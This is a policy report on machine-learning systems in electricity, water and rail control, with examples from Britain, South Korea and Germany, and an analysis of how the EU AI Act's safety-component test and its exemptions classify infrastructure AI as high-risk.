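# Oversight of AI in power, water and transport control systems, and the human rights consequences of failure

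## How AI is used to run power, water and transport

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water and transport whose loss would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. Computers have run much of it for decades, and operators are now adding artificial intelligence. This is mostly machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Such software forecasts solar power for Great Britain's national control room, sets chemical doses at drinking-water plants in South Korea and, in Germany, helps suggest which train should go first. Some laws and assessment methods single out certain AI systems for close scrutiny and leave the rest largely to the operator. Judging whether they have chosen the right systems requires knowing what the software does in practice.

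### What a control system does

A control system consists of the sensors, computers, operators and actuators that keep a physical process within set limits. For example, a plant that makes drinking water from a river has to remove fine particles that will not settle by themselves, so it adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes them clump together and sink. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, while too much wastes money and can upset the treatment. The right dose changes with the river and can change quickly after a storm.

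The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a basic control system as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the cloudiness (turbidity) of water, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. An actuator carries out the command, for example by speeding up or slowing down a dosing pump. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. Loops can be nested, so that the output of one determines the set point of the next, and a single cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

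Operators work from a control room, where screens show the readings and let them change set points or take over by hand. In larger networks, a control centre collects data from remote sites every few seconds or once a minute and sends commands back. In NIST's railway example, the system stops a train before it enters a section of track that is flooded or occupied by another train.

In closed-loop control, software changes the physical process without a person approving each step. Ordinary dosing controllers already work this way without AI. With machine learning, the commands come from a model fitted to past data instead of a formula that an engineer can read.

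Some plants also have a separate protection system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the process to a safe state, often by shutting it down. Suppose the water plant has a second turbidity meter at its outlet, wired to a valve that closes if the treated water becomes too cloudy. The valve will close even if the dosing controller has failed completely. Engineers often keep protection independent of ordinary control for this reason, although NIST notes that some newer products combine the two. According to NIST, the most formal kind of protection system, the safety instrumented system, is used chiefly in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. A waterworks may have only an alarm and an operator who answers it, so whether a safety system will catch a failure depends on what the plant has installed.

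### Five roles for AI

AI can enter this arrangement at five points, each closer than the last to the water itself.

| Role | What the software does at the water plant | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts tomorrow's water demand or river turbidity | Staff plan ahead |
| Warning | Flags a dosing pump that vibrates abnormally | An operator inspects the pump |
| Recommending | Proposes a coagulant dose | An operator accepts or rejects it |
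| Changing settings in closed loop | Sets the dose | The pump changes speed at once |
| Protection | Detects unsafe water and closes the outlet | Supply stops |

In the first three roles the AI is an advisory tool: it gives a forecast, warning or recommendation, and a person acts on it.

The best-documented use of AI in forecasting is in electricity. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, so the grid operator pays for reserve, which is generating capacity kept ready in case the forecast is wrong. Solar power makes forecasting harder because clouds move. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a machine-learning tool called Quartz Solar in its control room, according to its *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. The tool combines satellite images with weather data to forecast up to 36 hours ahead, and updates the forecast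 every minute. Control-room staff use the forecast to decide how much reserve to hold. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) described the tool as newly deployed in November 2025.

NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the close-down report of the research project, found that the operator's 2021 model missed actual national solar output by 650 megawatts on average. The project's first models cut that to 233 megawatts for forecasts up to two hours ahead, and later ones to 190. By comparison, solar output in Great Britain reached a record 14,023 megawatts on 8 July 2025. When the project team reran a later version on past data, they found that the grid could have held almost 100 megawatts less reserve. NESO puts the saving at about £30 million a year and thinks it could reach £150 million by 2035, but gives no working for either sum.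 The error figures are more reliable, but they compare the new tool with a model from 2021, and its advantage over today's best conventional forecast might be smaller.

K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses AI to warn staff of equipment faults. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a member of its staff, describes software that reads vibration sensors on pumps and motors. The software looks for signs of misalignment, a worn bearing or a damaged impeller and alerts staff before the machine breaks down. Shin puts the saving in inspection costs at $3.15 million a year. Cameras with video analysis watch the same sites for smoke, leaking pipes, intruders, workers who have fallen and workers without helmets. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Develops Digital Water Distribution Network Control System* describes a related tool, at an earlier stage, that detects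 abnormal conditions in the pipes beyond the plant. The South Korean research institute behind it announced that it had developed the system, but did not announce that a utility was using it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, cautions that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. It advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the software seldom makes mistakes. If one reading in 10,000 comes from a failing pump, and the software wrongly flags one healthy reading in 1,000, staff will face about ten false alarms for every true one.

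On Germany's railways, AI recommends actions to dispatchers. DB InfraGO, which manages most of the national network, gives some of its dispatchers an assistant called ADA-PMB. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025), written by two members of the company's staff, explains how it works. The program takes a snapshot of where the trains are, lists the routes and speeds open to each, and searches for the combination that causes the least total delay at passenger stops, giving some trains priority over others. It has 60 seconds to search, and it discards any answer that could be more than 10% worse than the best possible one. The dispatcher then sees suggestions, such as letting a fast train overtake a slow one, in a window beside the main control screen. A dispatcher who agrees telephones the signaller responsible for that stretch of line, who carries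 out the change.

Machine learning plays only a small part here. It supplies hints about likely train speeds, which help a conventional mathematical optimiser finish in time. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned system because nobody could easily explain its choices or prove that they were the best available, and because DB InfraGO must treat competing train companies equally. They list six active areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day, and describe the benefit qualitatively, citing favourable and critical feedback from users and a noticeable effect in daily operation. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* traces the tool to a 2020 pilot on Berlin's suburban railway and counts four regions in 2025. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the company plans to build the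 suggestions into dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027 and replace the telephone calls with digital messages. Dispatchers will still decide, but accepting a suggestion will take much less effort than it does now, and how far operators come to rely on such advice affects what happens when it is wrong.

At K-water's Hwaseong plant, AI controls water treatment without needing an operator's approval. Shin describes closed-loop control over all eight treatment processes, from the intake valves to the final disinfection, with a new prediction every one to five minutes. In the dosing step, sensors read the temperature, acidity, turbidity and electrical conductivity of the incoming water, and one model sorts the water into one of ten types. Other models, with versions for normal water, high turbidity, heavy rain and excess algae, predict the right dose from one to three years of the plant's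 own records. The system then sets the dose, checks the treated water and corrects itself. Previously, an operator ran laboratory tests, consulted a reference table and adjusted the dose by hand, which took more than half an hour when the river changed suddenly. Visitors from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) also describe AI running the inlet valves, dosing and filtration at Hwaseong.

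Shin reports a 4% cut in chemicals at the pilot plant and savings of about $6.8 million a year in electricity, chemicals and maintenance across the programme. The programme cost $34.6 million, so it would pay for itself in roughly five years. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from Blue Dot Network, an international scheme that certifies infrastructure projects, reports larger cuts at the one plant, of 14% in chemicals and 10% in power. Shin also lists 43 plants as established nationwide, while Blue Dot Network treats the savings from expansion to 43 plants as a projection. The sources may use different dates and baselines, so neither difference is necessarily an error, but the 14% figure is not settled.

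The waterworks of Daejeon, a large South Korean city, also announced full operation of closed-loop AI dosing at one plant from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a more cautious closed-loop system from KICT, a Korean public research institute. Seven models predict the dose every hour, and a digital twin, a computer simulation of the plant, tests each prediction before the real pumps receive it. In a 12-week official verification, the plant used 6.88% less chemical on average while its water stayed clear.

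Huang, Chen and colleagues, a Taiwanese team, based their dosing system on a model of the coagulation reaction. In *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, they point out that most machine-learning systems for dosing learn from what human operators did, and that operators differ from one another. A model trained on operators' records may copy their habits, including bad ones.

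The savings at the Korean plants are real, and reacting faster to a muddy river may be worth more than the chemicals saved. But the reported results mainly measure cost and consumption. Shin gives "zero human error" as an outcome without counting errors before or after. A plant could use less coagulant every ordinary day and still get the dose badly wrong in a once-in-a-decade flood. Blue Dot Network counts it as a strength that the system removes reliance on manual intervention during crises, but this depends on whether the models have learned from enough crises.

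None of the operators described here uses a learned model for protection, that is, to decide when to shut a process down. The closest example is in CISA's table of established and potential uses, which lists small pre-trained models that run inside local controllers for tasks that include "maintaining a known safe state". CISA doubts that AI can meet the strict safety standards of such control environments, and it advises that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

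There is no reliable count of how common each of these roles is. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports and other literature on finance, energy and water, but could not establish how many of the thousands of organisations in those sectors used AI, or for what. They judged its use in monitoring and controlling physical equipment to be "fairly limited", partly because operators feared errors. The deployments described above have advanced since that paper appeared in October 2024. A year later, CISA described predictive models as typical of a plant's operational layers and language models as typical of its office networks. It also noted that some equipment now arrives with AI already built in, so an operator may be running AI it did not intend to buy.

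### Scrutiny, and who gets it

Close scrutiny of an AI system usually has four parts. A risk assessment, done before the system is switched on, sets out how it could fail and who would be harmed. In independent testing, someone other than the developer checks whether the system works, as in the 12-week Korean verification. Registration puts the system on a list that a regulator, and sometimes the public, can consult. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, because a model can become less accurate as conditions become less like the data it learned from.

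CISA's voluntary guidance advises operators to try AI on test equipment before using it in a live plant, keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and decide in advance when the plant will switch to non-AI control. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, warns that reliance on AI that fails could bring "catastrophic disruption" and asks for risk assessments throughout a product's life. Australian operators must by law have a risk management programme, but the Centre says they have "broad discretion" over how they manage the hazards.

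Compulsory scrutiny requires money and skilled staff, which small utilities often lack, and nobody could sensibly apply it to every program in a plant. CISA's broad definition of AI includes even the simple if-then switching routines that have run industrial equipment for decades. Lawmakers and assessors therefore first decide which systems get a full assessment. They often ask whether a system is a safety device and whether it makes decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the test for AI in infrastructure is whether it is a "safety component".

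The water plant's dosing software is meant to keep the water clear and use fewer chemicals, while separate equipment closes the outlet in an emergency. On a narrow reading, the software is neither a safety device nor a system for making decisions about individuals, although everyone in the city drinks the water it helps treat. The camera that looks for missing helmets seems far more like a safety device, although it plays no part in treating the water. Britain's solar forecast is similarly described as a way to lower costs. In Germany, a regulator does check the train assistant, but according to Trackopedia it checks for neutrality between train companies.

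There are reasonable arguments for letting such systems through. A good protection system limits the damage from a bad dose whether a person or a model chose it, and operators already have to follow other rules on water quality and reliability. Delay can also harm people if the software would have reacted to the storm in minutes and the operator needed half an hour. The strength of these arguments depends on whether the plant's protection is independent, whether the models' data included a flood, and whether anyone can still dose by hand. Neither triage question covers these facts. A system whose failure would affect a whole city might therefore pass the screen before anyone had asked what its failure would do. The central question in the oversight of infrastructure AI is whether the present rules allow this.

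## How EU law decides which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates high-risk systems more strictly than any other AI it permits. Providers, the companies that develop or market AI systems, classify their own products, and national authorities can check the classification. For a tool that doses drinking water or forecasts electricity demand, the classification depends largely on whether the tool is a "safety component", a term lawmakers redefined in July 2026.

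Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for an AI system to be classified as high-risk. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas ranging from hiring to border control and covers power, water and road traffic. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws and covers trains and aircraft. The most detailed account of both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Two months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The draft guidelines still quote the old definition, so anyone classifying a system today must read the two texts together.

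### What Annex III covers

Point 2 of Annex III names six kinds of infrastructure: electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure such as data centres. AI in these sectors is high-risk only if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing or operating them. The European Commission can add uses to the list through secondary legislation, but a national regulator cannot, even if it finds a dangerous tool that the list doesn't cover.

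Other EU laws determine part of what the list covers. Water includes sewage as well as drinking water, and electricity includes generation, storage and the running of power markets. The Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production because separate treaties and laws govern nuclear power. The electrical side of a nuclear plant could still come under point 2. The list does not include railways.

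Lawmakers explained in Recital 55, one of the passages that precede the Act's articles, that they included infrastructure because a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" and cause "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, also describes these systems by what could happen to people if they fail. The legal test, however, is whether the software is a safety component, regardless of how many people a failure would affect or how long the disruption would last.

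### Two ways to be a safety component

Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A program that monitors treated water and shuts the outlet when the water turns cloudy fulfils a safety function. A program that sets the coagulant dose to save chemicals may not, but it can still meet the definition if a wrong dose would put people's health at risk.

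The Digital Omnibus kept both alternatives and spelled out the first. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. Intended purpose means the use the provider describes in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. The provider therefore largely decides whether its software has a safety function, but it has much less control over the second alternative, whether a failure would be dangerous.

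EU lawmakers also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which affect infrastructure. Under Article 6(1a), AI does not count as a safety component if its users employ it solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, AI systems whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety shall qualify as safety components", even if Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude them. Article 6(1a) applies to the whole Act, so it and its exception cover AI in power grids as well as in toys and lifts.

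The word "solely" means that a tool sold both to cut costs and to prevent overloads does not qualify for the exclusion. "Would endanger" is stricter than "could endanger", but endangering people means putting them at risk, so nobody has to show that a failure would certainly injure someone. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so an efficiency tool whose failure could wreck a transformer but hurt nobody might stay excluded, even though the definition in Article 3(14) still covers property.

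Lawmakers explained in a recital that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked "extending the high-risk classification of AI systems beyond what is justified". They plainly wanted a narrower category, but instead of deleting the failure test, they restated it in mandatory language.

### The Commission's narrower test for infrastructure

The European Commission's draft guidelines, written before these amendments, set a more demanding test for infrastructure. The Commission would assess a system "primarily in the light of the protective function" it performs. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and thereby reduce a risk of physical harm to people or damage to property. AI that merely informs, supports, organises or optimises would not qualify.

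The Commission lists six functions that qualify:

- detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm or damage
- detecting a need for maintenance that, if ignored, may lead directly to harm
- preventing harm, for example by stopping equipment from starting when it behaves abnormally
- controlling or limiting possible harm
- reducing the consequences of a dangerous event, for example through a safe stop
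- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

An AI system counts "only if" it performs one of these functions. Article 3(14) also covers systems with other purposes whose failure would endanger people, but the Commission does not apply that test separately. It does tell assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This is partly sensible, since a valve that closes when water is cloudy makes a dosing error less dangerous. But the Commission does not specify in the draft how independent the backup must be or who should test it, so two systems that back each other up could in theory both avoid high-risk classification.

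The emphasis on physical integrity suits a bridge collapse but fits some other infrastructure failures badly. A treatment plant in perfect mechanical order can send out contaminated water, and many power cuts leave the lines and transformers undamaged. People can still be harmed in both cases because the service has become unsafe or has stopped. The Commission writes that a traffic-analysis tool "may affect the availability of services" without being inherently responsible for harmful outcomes. That may be right for road traffic, but with water and electricity, people are often harmed because they lose the service.

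Whether an AI system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law under which each member state identifies the operators it considers critical. The Commission reads this to mean that AI is high-risk only if one of those operators uses it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system falls outside the category when an undesignated operator deploys it. Identical software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at its neighbour.

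Providers must classify a system before they sell it, but they may not know that a customer is a designated operator, because designations can be confidential. The European Commission says that a provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a designated operator can demand compliance in its contract without explaining why. If the operator does not know to do this, or forgets, the provider may sell a high-risk system without knowing it.

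Requiring the operator to be designated has advantages. It relies on a judgement governments have already made about which operators matter most, and it spares small utilities that would struggle with the paperwork. But the requirement is an interpretation, added to the description of infrastructure the Commission uses, which covers any asset, network or system "necessary for the provision of the essential services". It also considers operators one at a time. Fifty small water companies could all run the same faulty model and together serve more people than a designated company, yet under this interpretation none of them would have a high-risk system.

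### Why the Article 6(3) exception matters little here

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3). The exception applies if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but a system that profiles individuals cannot.

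The exception will rarely apply to infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald observe that a system that directly protects a plant does more than sort documents or tidy up finished work, and the European Commission rules the exception out for an AI fire-alarm controller in a data centre. A control-room tool could not easily qualify as preparatory either. According to the Commission, a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the case at hand plays too large a part in the decision.

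Most infrastructure AI falls outside the high-risk category before Article 6(3) becomes relevant, because its provider concludes that it is not a safety component. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A provider whose system was never on the high-risk list has neither duty, so an authority searching the database would have no sign that the system exists.

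### The Commission's examples

The European Commission illustrates its test with examples of both high-risk and non-high-risk systems. Four of these examples show roughly where the Commission separates the two.

| System | Result in the draft | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | High-risk | It limits possible harm to road users and vehicles |
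| AI that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | Not high-risk | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm |

The traffic-light controller is the easiest high-risk example to understand because it changes the lights by itself, and a mistake could send two streams of cars into each other. The Commission excludes a traffic-analysis platform that works with similar live data but does not directly trigger changes on the road. One might infer from these examples that closed-loop control systems are high-risk and advisory tools are not.

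The pressure sensor does not fit that rule, because it only reports a reading. Neither does a program that forecasts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. The Commission counts both as high-risk, although they would ordinarily be called advisory tools. It also includes another advisory tool, a real-time translator that helps a control centre talk to drivers, because clear communication contributes to safety.

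The imbalance forecaster, which predicts gaps between electricity supply and demand, is the most revealing of the four. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and market participants, and lead them to run the wrong power stations or make poor trades. It says this "can affect grid stability" and so "can lead to malfunctioning in electricity supply". It still places the system outside the category because the link to harm is not direct.

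#### Two anomaly detectors

The difficulty of classification is clearest in two systems that both look for anomalies in data from a working electricity grid. The European Commission treats the first as high-risk because it monitors the grid and supports decisions about "critical functions, such as power load distribution, grid stability, or shutdown procedures". It does not treat the second as high-risk. That system's output might, for example, be "the basis for future improvements in operating the power grid", and a human operator checks what it finds.

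The Commission's two examples can reasonably be distinguished by urgency, since engineers might use one tool next month to plan upgrades, while operators watch the other as they decide whether to shut down a line. But the Commission explains the exclusion more broadly, which makes the examples inconsistent. It says that an anomaly detector used "when operating electricity grids", whose results an operator checks, merely enriches that person's decision-making and "lacks a direct safety function". The high-risk detector also supports a person's decisions, so a provider could accurately describe the same software either way.

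The reliance on a human check also conflicts with the Commission's general approach. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, since it does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from classification as high-risk. If a system can avoid that classification because a human operator is involved, the operators who most need training and information for that job may never receive what the Act would have required.

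Providers cannot always avoid high-risk classification through careful wording. The European Commission warns them that a broad description of a product will usually bring foreseeable high-risk uses within its intended purpose. Excluding such uses in the terms of service will not help if the advertising promotes them. An authority could therefore disregard a label like "future improvements" when the provider's sales staff demonstrate the tool in live control rooms, but only if it knows about the tool.

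#### Other pairs that are hard to reconcile

A third grid tool, which warns the control centre of impending outages, is outside the category. The European Commission reasons that it is one precaution among several and that, even if it wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages, where the tool gives no warning and an operator who has come to rely on it does nothing.

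The Commission also excludes road-maintenance software, partly because the road network can function without it. Yet it includes a system that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges, which it describes as an extra safeguard that "is not needed for managing bridges". It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, although detection is one of the six qualifying functions. The Commission also states that a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, who would seem to include intruders, is not a safety component. However, it includes cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of an electricity site.

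Some of these may be slips that the final version will correct, but they have a common source. The Commission asks whether protection is "direct", which is a matter of degree, so people will judge it differently. A provider with a new product would find it hard to predict the answer from the examples.

### The gas boiler and the power grid

The draft takes a different approach to products under Annex I, where the European Commission reads Article 3(14) as two separate tests, either of which can make a system a safety component. Its main example is an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system's purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, since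 the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

The Commission applies the same reasoning to software that times the closing of lift doors, helps a car stay in its lane or directs the spraying of farm chemicals. The provider may intend the software to improve efficiency or convenience, but a fault could injure someone. The Commission recommends that assessors read the instructions and marketing for the purpose test, and study the system's design for the failure test to work out how it could fail and with what effects.

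This part of the draft also gives a much fuller account of failure, which includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and models whose performance drifts over time. "Endangerment" means an increase in hazard, which can occur when AI "prevents a protective response". The possibility of endangerment must be more than theoretical, and financial loss, inconvenience and minor deterioration of a service do not count.

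There seems to be no good reason to limit this reasoning to the boiler. A fault in the combustion optimiser threatens one household, whereas a fault in the imbalance forecaster could affect a region, yet only the optimiser is subject to the failure test. (To be high-risk, the optimiser must also be part of a kind of appliance that requires independent safety assessment.) Article 3(14) contains a single definition, and nothing in it confines the failure test to products.

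For products, the Commission already excludes merely theoretical dangers, and it could apply the same limit to a grid. It could object that an engineer can trace the faults of a bounded object like a boiler, while a grid connects thousands of decisions. If any contribution to instability counted, the weather forecast might become a safety component. That is a good reason to require a realistic path from the fault to the harm, but a much weaker reason not to ask whether a fault could cause harm.

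### Do the exclusions survive Article 6(1b)?

The amended Act makes the narrow reading harder to defend. Under Article 6(1b), a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and the paragraph does not contain the word "direct" or the phrase "physical integrity". It also applies to systems whose only purpose is optimisation, so a tool can no longer be excluded solely because it is supportive or meant to improve efficiency.

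Article 6(1), which deals with products, and point 2 of Annex III both cover AI "intended to be used" as a safety component. The European Commission does not read the phrase in Article 6(1) as excluding the boiler optimiser or the lift doors. It is therefore hard to defend the draft by arguing that the same phrase in point 2 excludes a system its provider intends only for optimisation, before Article 6(1b) is considered. If a system intended to save gas can also be "intended to be used" as a safety component, so should a system intended to save electricity. A court might still distinguish the two settings, but it would need a reason that is not in the draft.

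A test based on the consequences of failure would give different results for different exclusions. The exclusion for demand forecasting would probably stand in the ordinary case, because a bad forecast costs money but does not cut off power if the grid has adequate reserves and separate protective equipment. The Commission's reason for this exclusion, that other systems handle the core safety functions, is already close to such a test. That reason should hold except where those functions depend on the forecast, so a provider would need to know something about the grid on which its customer runs the software.

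The Commission has described most of the steps by which the imbalance forecaster could cause harm. A misleading forecast can make the grid unstable, which can cause a fault in the supply. The Commission has not described how that fault would endanger people. A long power cut to homes and hospitals would, but a brief flicker would not. The Commission also writes only that these things "can" happen, which does not show that a failure "would" endanger health. Article 6(1b) therefore does not automatically make the forecaster high-risk. But the provider can no longer just point to the absence of a direct link, and would have to consider how much the operator relies on the forecast and what would catch an error.

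The outage-warning tool and the second anomaly detector could contribute to harm by failing to give a warning. That failure would not itself damage the grid, but it can prevent a protective response, which the European Commission treats as endangerment in the case of products. Both tools should remain excluded from the high-risk category if operators continue to watch the grid by other means, but may not if operators have reduced their own checks because the software is good. The same applies to predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline, which the Commission excludes on the ground that existing safety systems "remain independently operational".

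It is less clear whether cybersecurity tools are high-risk. The Commission excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity in infrastructure, relying on Recital 55, but accepts that a security component in an ordinary product can qualify if its failure would endanger people. Article 6(1b) makes no exception for cybersecurity, and recitals help to interpret EU law but cannot override its articles. But lawmakers left Recital 55 in place when they amended the Act, so they may have meant the exclusion to continue.

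Suppose a designated European water company installed a closed-loop dosing system like the one at Hwaseong. The system looks like optimisation under the draft, because its provider would advertise savings in chemicals and power and a wrong dose would not physically damage the plant. Article 6(1b) would require the company and its supplier to consider how a failure would affect the people who drink the water. If the plant had an independent turbidity meter and a valve that closes in time, a failure might cause a temporary shutdown. If the only safeguard were an alarm that one operator may miss, it would be difficult to argue that the software is not a safety component.

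### Why rail and aviation take a different route

Point 2 covers road traffic but not rail or air, so AI that manages trains or aircraft can become high-risk only through Annex I. The AI must be a product regulated by EU product law, or a safety component of one, and that law must require an independent assessment of the product's safety. The European Commission gives the example of an onboard train system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments.

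Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's own requirements apply to products in Section A, which include lifts and medical devices. Rail and civil aviation are in Section B, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly under Article 2(2), as amended. These are mainly the articles on classification, testing in real conditions and changes to other laws. EU lawmakers expect each sector's own legislation to incorporate the substantive requirements "in due course". In July 2026, they also moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

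The rationale for this arrangement is that railways and aviation had specialised regulators and demanding approval procedures long before machine learning. A second certification by people who know less about trains might add cost without making anyone safer. For aviation, lawmakers insisted that the new requirements must not interfere with the existing system of approval and enforcement. But protection then depends on when and how each sector's rules are updated, so a train system can be classified as high-risk for some time before anyone has to do anything differently.

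The Annex I route also focuses on products, while much of the AI in transport helps people run a network. ADA-PMB, the German assistant that suggests which train should go first, is outside point 2 because it does not manage road traffic. It could be high-risk under Annex I only as a safety component of a regulated rail product. It would probably fall outside that route too, because its purpose is to reduce delay and its advice affects trains only through a dispatcher and a signaller. Excluding it seems reasonable as far as collisions are concerned, provided that the signalling equipment prevents unsafe movements whatever the software suggests. But a fault that stopped a region's trains would be a loss of service, which the product route was not designed to address.

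### The case for a narrow test

The European Commission defends a limited category as proportionate. It argues that only some uses within the eight areas pose a significant risk, and that a closed list avoids "unnecessary regulatory burdens for the majority of AI systems" in those areas. The Digital Omnibus adds that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. A test based on purpose is also easier to apply in advance, because a provider knows what it built a forecasting tool to do but may not know how each customer's grid would respond to a bad forecast.

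These arguments are persuasive, especially as they apply to small suppliers. If every forecast and dashboard in a control room needed the full documentation required for high-risk systems, operators might keep older tools that perform worse. Classification also has no value in itself, and more paperwork about the AI will not help where good engineering already contains a failure.

The Commission's approach saves effort by leaving out what happens when the system fails, which is what matters most to the public. Applying Article 6(1b) as written would not make every dashboard high-risk. Most could be ruled out quickly because an operator could point to a working safeguard, so the burden would fall mainly on systems for which nobody could. Providers would have the added work of getting information from deployers, but somebody should have that information before software starts to influence a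 city's water or power.

If the test turns out to be too narrow, the Commission can add new uses to the Annex III list, which the Act requires it to review every year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance company, expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so that a provider who departs from them will need well-documented reasons.

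The consultation was due to close on 23 June 2026. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission extended it to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. The duties for high-risk infrastructure AI do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the Commission has time to rewrite its infrastructure examples around Article 6(1b) before providers have to act on them.

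## What EU law requires, and exempts, once infrastructure AI is high-risk

Suppose a water company's only safeguard against a wrong dose from its AI controller is an alarm that one operator may miss, and the supplier accepts that the controller is high-risk. The supplier (the provider) must then design, test and document the controller as the AI Act requires, and the water company (the deployer) must run it with trained staff. But the Act exempts them from several duties that apply to other high-risk systems, including the duty to study whose rights a failure would harm.

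### What the supplier and the water company must do

Article 9 requires the supplier to manage risk throughout the controller's life by identifying the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them and testing the result. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the controller to be relevant, reasonably representative of the setting in which it will work, and as free of errors as possible. Data from a run of dry years would probably not be enough for a plant on a river that floods.

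The controller must also keep automatic logs, so that engineers can work out what happened after a bad dose, and the company must store them for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Nobody could approve each dose from a controller that updates its prediction every few minutes, as the one at Hwaseong does. Overseers would have to watch for problems and take over when needed, and the company must assign this work to people with the training and authority to do it.

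Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to the controller's purpose, but it doesn't specify how accurate a dose must be. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, without requiring the plant to install a second turbidity meter and a valve that closes automatically. The delayed technical standards should make these requirements more concrete. After the sale, the supplier must follow a written plan to monitor the controller's performance. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish a template for such plans by 2 September 2027 and lets small suppliers use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

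No independent assessor has to check any of this before the controller goes live. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* web page, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own compliance. Under *Annex VI* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider examines its own quality management, documentation and design process. Only biometric systems, under point 1, may need a notified body, the EU's term for an officially designated outside assessor.

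Lawmakers explained this in Recital 125 by saying that existing certifiers knew about product safety and that other AI systems posed different risks, so outside assessment should be limited at first. That argument was reasonable in 2024, when few assessors could have judged a learned dosing model, but it becomes weaker as assessors gain experience. The Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure through secondary legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

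The supplier must repeat its assessment if it substantially modifies the controller. Changes that a learning system makes after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the supplier described them in advance. This is practical for a model that must adapt as a river changes, but a broad description could allow large changes without a new assessment.

### How infrastructure compares with welfare

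The exemptions are easiest to see beside a system that helps a public authority decide welfare claims, which is also high-risk under Annex III.

| Duty | AI that doses a city's drinking water | AI that helps decide welfare claims |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements (Articles 9 to 15) | Apply | Apply |
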